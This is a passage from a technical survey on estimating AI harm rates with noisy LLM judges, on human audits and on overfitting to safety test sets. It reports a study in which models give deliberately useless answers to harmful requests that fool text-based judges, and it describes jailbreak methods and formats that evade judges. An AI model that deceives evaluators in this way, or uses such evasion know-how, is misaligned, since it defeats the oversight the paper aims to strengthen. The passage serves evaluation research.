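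*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a pass-or-fail test. The tester sets a limit α₀ on the true risk and initially assumes that the system exceeds it. The system passes only if the judge flags so few responses that this assumption becomes implausible. The test is meant to pass a system at or over the limit no more than 5% of the time.

Experts first label a calibration set containing m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless responses. The judge labels the same responses, and comparing the two sets of labels gives estimates of TPR and FPR. The tester then translates the limit on harm into a limit on flags,

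q₀ = TPR·α₀ + FPR·(1 − α₀),

which is the rate at which the judge would flag a system exactly at the limit. Finally, the tester lowers this threshold to allow for chance:

c = q₀ − 1.645·√[ q₀(1 − q₀)/n + α₀²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α₀)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ].

The first term under the root is the sampling error in the judged rate over n responses. The other two come from errors in estimating TPR and FPR. The system passes if the judge flags less than c of its responses.

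Suppose the limit is 5% and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. The judge scores 10,000 responses, and the calibration set has 100 harmful and 400 harmless responses. The translated limit is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.25%. The three variance terms are 0.0000084, 0.0000023 and 0.0001072. The square root of their sum is 0.0109, and 1.645 times that is 0.0179. Subtracting this margin from the translated limit means the system passes only if the judged rate is below about 7.5%.

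A judged rate of 7.5% corresponds to a true risk of 2.9% under the judge equation. A system with that risk would pass about half the time, and one at 4% would usually fail, although both risks are under the limit. More than 90% of the variance comes from the FPR estimate, so judging another 100,000 responses would hardly reduce it.

Feng and colleagues compare their test with an "oracle" version in which the tester knows TPR and FPR exactly, and call the difference in performance the Oracle Gap. They also compare it with a method that uses no judge, in which experts label a random sample of the system's own responses. The table applies these comparisons to the example.

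| Method, with a 5% limit | True risk at which a system passes half the time |
|---|---|
| Judge with FPR of 5%, error rates known exactly | 4.4% |
| Judge with FPR of 1%, error rates estimated | 4.0% |
| 500 expert labels on random responses, no judge | 3.4% |
| Judge with FPR of 5%, error rates estimated | 2.9% |

All four methods aim for the same 5% chance of passing a system at the limit, so a higher figure is better. Using the judge with an FPR of 5% is therefore worse than using no judge and having experts apply the same 500 labels to the system's own responses.

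Feng and colleagues derive the general condition. For large samples with randomly drawn calibration responses, the judge helps only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [ α₀²·TPR(1 − TPR)/α + (1 − α₀)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − α) ] / [ α(1 − α) ].

The α(1 − α) on the right makes this hard to satisfy for rare harms. For a system close to a limit of 1%, a judge with a TPR of 90% beats the experts only if its FPR is below about 0.7%. Lee and colleagues reach a similar condition for estimating a rate. By their formula, a judge that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of response is worth using only if the true rate lies between 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they checked against human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, was good enough to beat human labels alone, though a judge succeeded on an easier benchmark. So the case for automated judges is weakest for the rare harms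 that matter most in safety tests, unless false alarms are very rare or people check the flagged responses.

### How far the guarantee goes

The experiments support the test under fairly favorable conditions. In simulations with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged responses, Feng and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and found that unsafe systems passed no more than about 5% of the time, even when the judge's FPR was 50% or higher. The noisy judge did make the test less able to pass safe systems, and at an FPR of 50% the test did no better than human labels alone. They found the same pattern with small models that classify toxic comments and hateful tweets, and with a chat model's responses from the SafeRLHF safety dataset.

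The method is much easier to apply at a limit of 25% than at the limits that matter for serious harms. At that rate, 100 random responses contain about 25 harmful ones from which to estimate TPR, compared with about one at a rate of 1%.

Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract to control false passes in finite samples, but their theorem is weaker. It bounds the chance of a false pass by 5% plus a remainder of the order of 1/√n + 1/√m₁ + 1/√m₀. In the worked example these terms add up to 0.16, before multiplication by an unstated constant. The remainder arises because the threshold relies on a normal approximation for the estimates. The proof also assumes that the judge's labels are independent of one another. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may fail for tiny calibration sets or rare failures, and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds for these cases.

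One of the paper's examples shows how a poor estimate of the judge's false positive rate (FPR) can let a bad classifier pass. A tweet classifier had a true error rate of 41%, above the limit of 30%. In a calibration set of only 25 tweets, the judge caught all 8 errors but also flagged 9 of the 17 correct classifications, giving an estimated FPR of 53%. This high estimate raised the threshold so far that the classifier passed with a judged error rate of 44.7%. But if the judge catches every error, a judged rate of 44.7% and a true rate of 41% imply an FPR of only about 6%. Overestimating the FPR can let a classifier pass when it should fail, so setting the FPR to zero is safe.

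Comparing the judged rate with the estimated FPR and TPR would have caught this. The judged rate must lie between the FPR and TPR whatever the true risk is, but 44.7% is below the estimated FPR of 53%, so the correction formula would have returned a negative error rate. An evaluator who sees a negative rate should distrust the calibration and not certify the system.

A second problem is that catching 8 out of 8 gives an estimated TPR of 100%, which makes the term TPR(1 − TPR) zero. The threshold therefore includes no allowance for error in that estimate, although eight catches in a row are compatible with a TPR as low as 69%. Lee and colleagues reduce this problem in their confidence interval by adding one success and one failure to each calibration count, which turns 8 out of 8 into 9 out of 10. In 10,000 simulated repetitions with 200 calibration labels, their 95% intervals contained the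 true value close to 95% of the time.

Evaluators can also narrow the Oracle Gap by assuming limits on the judge's error rates, for instance that it catches at least half of all harms. Feng and colleagues found that this helped most when there were fewer than 50 labels. However, their tightest limits were within 1% to 5% of the judge's actual error rates, which nobody would know in practice. They also warn that wrong limits can let unsafe systems pass.

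Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, take the limits from the calibration data instead. They confine TPR and FPR to 75% credible intervals and find the combination of α, TPR and FPR that best fits all the labels. This reduced the mean squared error of the estimated risk by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence. The method is useful for a best guess but does not provide a conservative bound, and mean squared error weights underestimates and overestimates of the same size equally.

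### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach does without TPR and FPR. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the judged rate on a large sample and correct it by the judge's average error on a small sample that experts have also labelled:

estimated risk = judged rate on the large sample + (experts' rate − judge's rate on the small sample).

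Suppose the small sample is the 200 scam responses, where the experts found 6% harmful and the judge 4%. If the judge flags 4.2% of another 10,000 responses, adding the 2-point gap between experts and judge gives an estimate of 6.2%. Its uncertainty comes mostly from the six responses on which the judge and experts disagreed, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 8.2%. The same normal approximation applied to the experts' 12 out of 200 alone gives 8.8%, so the 10,000 extra judgements lower the bound modestly.

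This method needs no model of how the judge errs, and a bad judge widens the interval but does not invalidate it. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the method usually passed more safe systems than their own test did, especially with poor judges, though it did not beat the oracle. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that the original version can be less precise than human labels alone when the judge's predictions are poor. Later versions fix this by giving the judge less weight.

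The basic interval is again valid only for large samples, which is a weakness when harms are rare. For 12 out of 200, the large-sample bound is 8.8%, but the exact Clopper-Pearson bound is about 9.5%. The problem is worse if the judge and experts agree on all 200 responses. The estimated error and its variance are then both zero, so the interval makes no allowance for judge error, even though 200 agreements are compatible with the judge missing harms in 1.5% of responses.

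Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide versions that do not rely on large samples, which bound the judged rate and the correction separately. A crude form uses the fact that the true risk is at most the judged rate plus the rate of missed harms. If the judge flags 20 of 2,000 responses and misses no harms in 200 labelled ones, the upper bounds on these two rates are 1.45% and 1.5%, so the true risk is at most about 2.9%, with at least 90% confidence.

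Song and colleagues warn against reusing the data that shaped the predictions. In their house-price example, this produced intervals that were too narrow. A team makes the same mistake if it rewrites its judge's instructions until the judge's verdicts match the labelled sample, because the judge's errors will look smaller on that sample than elsewhere. Feng and colleagues likewise require a separate set of labels for choosing the judge.

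### Error bounds in a public benchmark

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sends chatbots 12,000 confidential prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard and uses a group of language models to judge the responses. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025, *AILUMINATE*) tuned this group to miss as few harmful responses as possible, accepting a high rate of false alarms. They compute an upper bound on each score from the rate of missed harms and a lower bound from the rate of false alarms. The range between these bounds can span several of the benchmark's grades, and the researchers consider judge error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed.

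A judge that raises many false alarms and misses few harms overstates the raw percentage of harmful responses, which is the cautious direction. But most AILuminate grades depend on the ratio of a system's score to a reference system's score. A ratio of 3 or more earns "Poor", while one between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good". Ghosh and colleagues argue that the reference score has the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on grades.

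The judge equation suggests that a judge can be conservative for an absolute rate but lenient in a comparison, because false alarms add nearly the same amount to both scores and so pull their ratio towards 1. Suppose the reference system does harm in 1% of responses and another system in 4%, which should earn "Poor". A judge with an illustrative TPR of 95% and FPR of 5% would flag 5.9% and 8.6% respectively. The ratio falls from 4 to 1.46, and the grade becomes "Good". The top grade, "Excellent", avoids this problem because it requires an absolute rate of at most 0.1%.

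### Borrowed error rates

All of these corrections assume that the judge errs on the test responses as it did on the calibration responses. The methods that use TPR and FPR require the judge to catch the same share of harmful responses and flag the same share of harmless ones in both sets. The proportion of harmful responses may differ between the sets, so evaluators can fill a calibration set with harmful examples from other systems.

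Prediction-powered inference can give a wrong estimate even when the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the judge's average error also depends on how common harm is. Suppose a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% is calibrated on plain requests, of which 3% produce harm. It flags 7.55% of these, so the correction is −4.55 percentage points. If the testers then apply a strong attack that raises the true risk to 20%, the judge flags 22%, and the corrected estimate is about 17%, which is too low.

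A change in TPR or FPR also biases the Rogan-Gladen correction. Fiedler (2026) reports in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this bias grows as the gap between TPR and FPR shrinks. In one of Fiedler's tests, on biology questions, the same judge had a gap of 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. Sharing one calibration set between two models can even reverse their estimated order, with a confidence interval that excludes the true value. Fiedler recommends measuring the gap separately for each model before trusting a shared correction.

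The bound that ignores false alarms is inversely proportional to TPR, so it is too low if a shift has reduced TPR. For example, if the judge catches only 36% of the harmful responses to a new attack instead of 72%, the 2.0% in the first example should have been 4.0%. To correct this, experts can label responses from the system under test, under the attacks in the test. But at a true risk of 1%, they would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen responses to find 100 harmful ones.

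## Human checks of automated judges

Every correction in the last section depends on responses that people have labelled, and the choice of responses matters as much as their number. If people review only the responses that a judge flagged, they will find its false alarms but none of the harm it missed.

### From refusal phrases to useful answers

Early studies of jailbreaks, attacks meant to get past a model's refusals, often judged responses by a simple rule that counted any response without a stock phrase of refusal as a success for the attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared this rule and several other judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule's scores were 0.48 too high on average. One reason is that many attacks that stop a model from refusing also make it less capable. Another team had reported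 a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly, Lu and colleagues tried this, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent.

The StrongREJECT judge gives refusals a score of zero and grades other responses on how specific and convincing they are. Its average error was only 0.01, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On responses that people considered at least somewhat harmful, its scores were off by 0.20 on average. OpenAI's moderation filter gave scores that were 0.16 too low overall, which is the more dangerous direction of error.

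### An audit of flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested newer judges on a larger scale. It used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and five attacks on four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The first attack sent the plain request repeatedly. The second and third searched for a string of characters to add to the request, one of them guided by a judge's scores. The fourth used another model to rewrite the request, and the fifth, Best-of-N, tried up to 10,000 slightly garbled copies.

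People labelled 6,642 of the responses that a version of StrongREJECT had flagged, judging 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. The judge's precision, the share of its flags that were right, was therefore 22%.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did little better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Accuracy also depended on the model under attack. HarmBench's judge was right on as few as 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests, compared with 58% of Gemma-27B's. Changing the threshold for flagging a response as harmful did not help much. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, a judge called JailJudge ranked a random harmful response above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

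Some topics were easier to judge than others. Keeping only the 41 requests with the highest accuracy raised the average to 70%. The researchers propose these requests as a more reliable benchmark, but they selected them using the same human labels used to measure accuracy, so part of the improvement may be luck. Leaving out the hard requests also changes what the test measures, since subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence but no less harmful.

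The coin-flip result applies only to responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. Most attack attempts end in a refusal or an irrelevant reply. Judges usually classify these correctly, and few of them reached the labellers. If 95% of responses were plain refusals, a judge that classified all of those correctly and the rest by coin flip would be 97.5% accurate overall but useless on the responses that determine the attack success rate.

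### Why correcting for precision gives no upper bound

The researchers correct the attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. In one comparison, on the model Gemma-3-1B, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction removes false alarms but does not add back missed harm. Let q be the share of responses that the judge flags, π its precision, and m the share of unflagged responses that are harmful. Then

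true risk = π·q + m·(1 − q).

Multiplying the flag rate by the judge's precision counts only the harmful responses that the judge flagged, so the result can't be above the true risk. If a judge flags 20% of responses and 22% of its flags are right, the corrected rate is 4.4%. If 5% of the unflagged responses are also harmful, the true risk is 8.4%. Labels on flagged responses contain no information about how many unflagged responses are harmful, so on that evidence alone the true risk could be as high as 84.4%.

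The researchers left out unflagged responses because labelling them would have spent most of the budget on obvious refusals. Labelling only flagged responses is a reasonable way to study false alarms, but it can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed.

False alarms can hide real harm. Testers usually count a request as a success for the attacker once the judge flags one response, and many stop there. If that flag was a false alarm, they may have stopped before a real success, whereas an attacker who received nonsense would try again. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request. If the judge had a precision of 22% and its errors were independent, ten flagged responses would include at least one harmful response 92% of the time. Responses to the same request often share faults, so the real figure is probably lower.

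### How much harm judges miss

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) directly measured how often automated judges miss harm. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses with human labels and had a language model rewrite them in other styles. A person labelled the new versions and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. The researchers also added harmless text to the original responses without removing the harmful part.

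| Harmful responses missed, out of 50 | Original | Told as a story | Harmless text added after | Harmless text added before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 35 | 14 | 45 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 50 | 50 |

WildGuard was the best judge on the original responses and the worst on the padded ones, so a judge that makes few errors on ordinary responses can still fail on manipulated ones. The change of style is more worrying for routine tests because it can occur without any intent to deceive. Many attacks ask for a story, and HarmBench's judge missed three times as many harmful responses when they were written as stories. A correction based on the miss rate for the original responses would therefore leave the estimated risk too low. These rates are imprecise because there were only 50 harmful responses, and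 the 18 misses are compatible with a miss rate anywhere from 23% to 51%.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The larger set has 400 responses, including refusals, and the smaller has 330 responses without refusals, 73 of them harmful. JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answers to them, did best on both. The published rates imply that it missed about 20 of 211 harmful responses in the larger set and 6 of 73 in the smaller one. JailbreakBench's judge missed about 18 of the 73 but still had an accuracy of 85.5% on the smaller set, where marking every response safe would have given 78%.

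StrongREJECT did well in this comparison. By the same arithmetic, about 81% of its flags on the smaller set were right, compared with 22% in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The two studies used different versions of the judge and different models, but a lower rate of harmful responses could explain the gap by itself. With the error rates that Mu found, 22% of flags would be right if only about 2% of responses were harmful, which is plausible for an attack that makes thousands of attempts per request.

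Other judges miss harm more often than they raise false alarms. This was true of three judges in *UDHRBench* (2026), a test about human rights, one of them by fourteen to one in one setting. Another judge's safety filter often refused to assess the violating responses. If evaluators drop such refusals from the count, they leave out violations and the estimated risk falls. Mu used a model without safety training as the judge to reduce this problem.

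### Answers that only sound harmful

A model may also respond to a harmful request with an answer that looks helpful but is useless. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) report in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that some leading models do this even when they could refuse, and that more capable models do it more convincingly. The answers fooled all the tested judges that rely only on the text, but simple classifiers that use the model's internal activity detected them reliably.

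Whether a flag on such an answer is a false alarm depends on how the evaluators define harm. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model complied, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. If they had required the answer to work, the share of correct flags might have been even lower than 22%.

Useless answers raise the estimated risk, which is cautious, but evaluators should not treat this as a safety margin. Panfilov and colleagues found that models' tendency to give such answers varies unpredictably, even within one model family. If the next version of a model answered the same requests accurately, the danger would increase while the judge's score stayed the same.

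In *Training with Honeypots*, Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately train models to produce nonsense if an attack gets past their refusals. In one example, the instructions for sending hate mail begin with finding "invisible stamps". Four automated judges classified the answer as harmful, but a person did not. A developer who relied on those judges would measure no benefit from this defence.

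### When an attack follows the judge

Judges often guide attacks as well as score them. Best-of-N, for example, makes many attempts and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand. In 10,000 attempts against a model that never gives a harmful response, it will flag about ten, and the attack will count as a success.

Other attacks repeatedly change the prompt to raise the judge's score, so they will move towards any tone or format that raises the score, even if it doesn't make the answer more useful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tracked human ratings during such attacks and found no clear rise in harmfulness. However, people saw only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the attacks may have produced harmful responses more often over time without making each one more harmful.

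A search guided by a judge can also underestimate the worst case. If the judge misses harm in a response, the search may abandon a promising line of attack. Relabelling the final responses can't correct this, because they don't include the ones that attack would have produced. Having a second judge or people check a sample of the discarded attempts could at least show whether any had succeeded.

### Agreement between judges

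Testers often check one judge against another because it is cheaper than asking people. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), two judges agreed on 361 of 400 responses, but 325 of those were responses that both called safe. Of the 62 that one judge flagged, the other cleared 26. Without human labels, nobody can tell which judge was right about those 26, or whether both missed harm among the 325.

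Judges that agree may also be wrong together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each of which 100 people had also answered. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The formula for effective sample size, with judges in place of prompts, then gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes.

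Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote agreed with the majority of people 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

These were not safety questions, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same pattern in its labels. Three of its judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% on responses that all the other judges got wrong. On several requests, the judges agreed almost completely but were usually wrong.

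Using better models or a different kind of judge may not prevent judges from making the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of automated grader. Treating a response as harmful if any judge flags it reduces missed harm but increases false alarms, and it can't catch harm that every judge misses.

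### Error rates that do not carry over

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) is unusual in publishing error rates for its judge, a group of language models. On 859 responses labeled by humans, the judge missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. In the benchmark itself, it flagged only 18.65% of responses to attacks. Because this is below the 37.9% false-alarm rate, the standard correction for judge errors gives an impossible harm rate of minus 42%.

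The published false-alarm rate therefore can't apply to the whole benchmark. The 859 responses came from 15 requests and a different group of systems, and probably included a larger share of borderline cases. The rate of missed harm may also differ in the benchmark, and nobody can tell from these figures whether it is higher or lower. MLCommons warns against treating its absolute rates as precise. It also chose the judge using the same 859 labels it used to measure the judge's error rates, which tends to make those rates look lower than they are.

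Judges also differ in how they handle particular models. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two new judges gave attack success rates about 30% apart on responses from two of its models. This is another reason to measure a judge's errors separately for each model, as Fiedler advises.

### Finding what the judge marked safe

To measure missed harm, people have to read a random sample of the responses that the judge marked safe. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) comes close to this design, drawing 185 of 6,830 responses at random from groups defined by model and test condition. Two people labelled them without seeing the model's name or the automatic verdicts. By their labels, the main judge had raised six false alarms and missed one harmful response.

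The published agreement statistics imply that about 15 of the 185 responses were harmful. The judge missed one of them, which is compatible with it missing as much as 28% of all harmful responses. That miss is more informative as a share of the roughly 165 responses the judge cleared. Assuming simple random sampling, at most 2.8% of cleared responses are harmful, with 95% confidence. This bounds m directly, so evaluators don't need to collect many harmful responses to estimate the judge's TPR.

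Some audits sample equal numbers of responses that the judge called safe and unsafe. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), people labelled 100 of each. They agreed with the judge on 93% of the responses, and the researchers concluded that it slightly understated harm. The size of the understatement depends on how many responses the judge normally calls safe. Suppose that 8 of the 14 disagreements were missed harms and 6 were false alarms. If the judge calls 5% of all responses unsafe, the true rate is 0.05 × 94% + 0.95 × 8%, or 12.3%, more than twice the reported 5%.

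In a full audit, a judge might flag 300 of 10,000 responses, and experts might read all 300 and confirm that 120 are harmful. The experts then read a random sample of 600 from the 9,700 responses that the judge cleared and find no harm. This gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the harm rate among the cleared responses, and of 1.7% among all 10,000. If the experts had found two harmful responses in the sample, the overall bound would be 2.2%. To extend the 1.7% bound to new responses under the same conditions, the evaluators also have to allow for chance in the number of confirmed harms, which raises the bound to about 1.9%, with at least 90% confidence.

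Rarer harms require experts to read many more responses. To show that no more than 0.01% of cleared responses are harmful, they would have to read about 30,000 of them without finding any harm. They can save some effort by reading more of the responses that seem likely to hide harm, such as those on which two judges disagree. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) used a sample of this kind and warned that the sample's proportions are not success rates. Evaluators can correct for this by weighting the responses if they know each one's chance of selection. For example, if experts read one in 20 of the responses that all judges cleared, each harmful response they find there counts as 20.

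Every group of responses that the judge cleared should have some chance of being selected for human review, however confident the judge is. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), a person confirmed all 14 of the audited labels that marked a response as harmful. But 2 of 29 responses that the judge had attributed to the model misunderstanding the prompt were harmful, and the judge had reported high confidence in all its labels.

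Human annotators also disagree. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one annotator marked 161 of 1,050 responses as harmful and another marked 103, so the estimated risk is 15.3% or 9.8% depending on the annotator. A written policy and a discussion of disputed cases can reduce the disagreement. For a conservative bound, evaluators can count any response still in dispute as harmful. They can also mix known harmful responses into the sample as positive controls, because a tired annotator who has just read 500 refusals may miss the next harmful response.

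## Overfitting to public test sets: theory and comparisons with unseen prompts

Human reviewers can correct a judge's verdicts, but they can't tell whether a model would have refused a prompt its developer had never seen. A model can score well on a public test set in three ways that have little to do with safety.

Contamination means that test items are in the training data. Anyone can copy a public list of harmful requests, so it may turn up in the web text that a developer collects, and the model may learn to refuse those specific wordings. Tuning means that developers adjust a defence until it stops the attacks they know. This can happen even if no test item enters the training data. Selection means that developers try many versions of a system and keep the one with the best score, which can mislead them even if nobody has read the prompts.

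### Choosing the version with the best score

Suppose a company builds 20 versions of its scam-email assistant. All of them have a true risk of 5%, but the company doesn't know this, so it tests each version on 200 prompts and releases the one with the fewest harmful responses. The scores differ only by luck. A typical version gives about ten harmful responses, but the best of the 20 gives fewer than five on average, so the company reports a risk of about 2.4%. On 200 new prompts, the released version would score about 5%.

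Simulating this contest many times would give the figures below, which follow from the binomial distribution.

| Versions compared | Winner's average score | Chance that the winner's 95% upper bound is below the true 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 3% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 13% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 41% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 93% |

The last column shows what happens if the company calculates a Clopper-Pearson bound for the winner as though it had tested no other version. The figures apply when chance affects each version's score independently. If all the versions fail on the same prompts, their scores rise and fall together, and picking the lowest understates the risk by less.

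The company can correct the bound by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of versions. With 20 versions, it calculates a 99.75% bound for each. The chance that any of these bounds is too low is then at most 5%, however the scores are related. If the winner gave five harmful responses, its bound rises from 5.2% to 7.4%.

This repair works only if the company counts every version it tried. In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, Silver (2026) points out that researchers now do much of their adjusting by rewording prompts, which they can do in endless ways, and thinks this is more likely than ever to leak the test set. Researchers commonly publish the final prompts behind their results, so reviewers can inspect the wording but can't count the versions that came before it.

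### What repeated feedback gives away

Dividing the 5% by the number of versions also assumes that the company chose them all in advance. In practice, developers look at a score, change the system and test it again.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, describe how much overfitting can increase when a developer uses earlier test scores to choose new classifiers. Suppose a developer submits k classifiers to a test set of n items and learns each one's test accuracy. If the developer fixed all k in advance, the largest gap between test accuracy and true accuracy is of order √(log k / n), ignoring constant factors. If each choice can depend on earlier scores, the gap can reach order √(k/n). Going from 50 submissions to 5,000 raises √(log k / n) by about half, but raises √(k/n) tenfold.

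A simple attack shows where √(k/n) comes from. A test has 200 prompts, each equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and the attacker sees only each filter's overall accuracy. Without reading the prompts, the attacker submits 50 filters that label every prompt by a coin flip. Each usually scores within a few points of 50%. The attacker then reverses all the labels of any filter that scored below 50%, which raises the filters' average accuracy on this test set to about 52.8%. Finally, the attacker combines the 50 filters by majority vote on each prompt. The majority is right about 66% of the time on the test set but still only 50% of the time on new prompts.

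A developer can do something similar by accident. Adding a random sentence to an assistant's instructions will make it refuse a few test prompts it used to answer and answer a few it used to refuse. If the developer keeps every sentence that lowers the score, the instructions will come to suit those 200 prompts, although none of the sentences made the assistant safer.

Dwork and colleagues designed a reusable holdout, which adds random noise to its answers to limit what each score reveals. It draws on differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much any single item affects what the user sees, so the user can't fit a system to individual items. According to Feldman and colleagues, this lowers the worst-case gap from √(k/n) to roughly k^(1/4)/√n.

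Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Suppose the lowest harm rate so far is 5% and the margin is one percentage point. If a new version scores 4.6%, the published figure stays at 5%, so the developer learns almost nothing from an improvement that may be luck. With n test prompts, the error of the best published score is of order 1/n^(1/3), apart from a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of submissions.

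For rare harms, these guarantees are too weak to be much use. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the Ladder needs a million prompts to keep the error near one percentage point, and the reusable holdout needs 100,000 for the same error after 100 submissions. Both methods also need someone to keep the prompts secret and answer the queries, so they can't protect a public list, which developers can run privately as often as they like.

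*Characterization of Overfitting in Robust Multiclass Classification* (Xu and Liu, 2023) extends the theory to adversarial accuracy, where a classifier gets credit for an item only if it gives the right label under every small change an attacker may make to the input. With m labels, the possible overfitting is of order √(k/(mn)) while k is below about n/m, and of order k/n for larger k, ignoring logarithmic factors. Testing a system under attack therefore doesn't protect the test set from overuse. For some kinds of test data, though, the paper's proof guarantees much less overfitting than this upper limit allows. The theorem covers classifiers under small numerical changes, such as slightly altered images, so it is only an analogy for a chat model facing free-form attacks.

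### Why image classifiers overfitted so little

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of the overfitting that worst-case theory had long suggested for the most popular image test sets. They built a new ImageNet test set with the original procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but the models kept nearly the same order, and gains on the old images carried over to the new ones. Gains from overfitting would have disappeared. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

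Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, reached a similar conclusion without collecting new images. They shifted test images slightly to make a classifier fail, then reweighted the results. If the classifier is independent of the test set, the reweighted results should match the ordinary error rate, so a large mismatch is a sign of overfitting. As a positive control, they tried the method on the classifiers' own training images, and it detected the dependence every time. It detected no dependence on the ImageNet test set for the two designs they examined.

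Feldman and colleagues offer one explanation, which is that the number of submissions needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of labels, and ImageNet has 1,000. Their best attack on its 50,000 test images gained about 3% after 5,000 submissions. For a problem with two labels, √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test images, would be 32%.

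Safety tests lack most of this protection. A verdict is usually either harmful or safe, and many test sets have only a few hundred prompts. Developers also know in advance that the right response to every item on a list of harmful requests is to refuse it, so they can train on the list, whereas in an image test they have to guess hidden labels. A small error also matters more when the rate is low. A gap of three percentage points barely changes an accuracy of 75%, but it can make a harm rate of 4% look like 1%.

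### Safety filters on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models, which are separate filters that check requests and block those that look harmful. About 1,300 of the test prompts came from public collections, and Young's team wrote 145 new ones. The best filter overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. All nine filters in the published comparison did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

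These accuracies combine results on harmful and harmless prompts. The public set includes about 500 harmless conversations that a filter should let through, while the new set has only ten harmless prompts. A filter that lets almost everything through will therefore score well on the public set and badly on the new one, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. Young also gives each filter's overall accuracy on harmful prompts, so we can separate the two kinds of result. The ranges in the table allow for the filter getting any number of the ten new harmless prompts right, from none to all.

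| Filter | All prompts: public | All prompts: new | Harmful prompts only: public | Harmful prompts only: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

(These splits are approximate, since Young's counts by source add up to 1,545 prompts instead of the stated 1,445.) The fall for Qwen3Guard is far too large to be chance. But LlamaGuard-3-8B, which has a published gap of 26 points, catches about one in five harmful prompts in each set, so its gap comes almost entirely from the harmless conversations.

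Even the real falls may not be due to overfitting, because the new prompts differ in kind from the public ones. Many of the public prompts ask openly for something illegal, such as a script that hijacks other people's computers. Many of the new ones sound like ordinary office questions. In one, a person who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a database. Another asks what protects a company against social engineering, and a filter may well be right to let that question through. Young's team also wrote the new prompts in styles that they expected to succeed.

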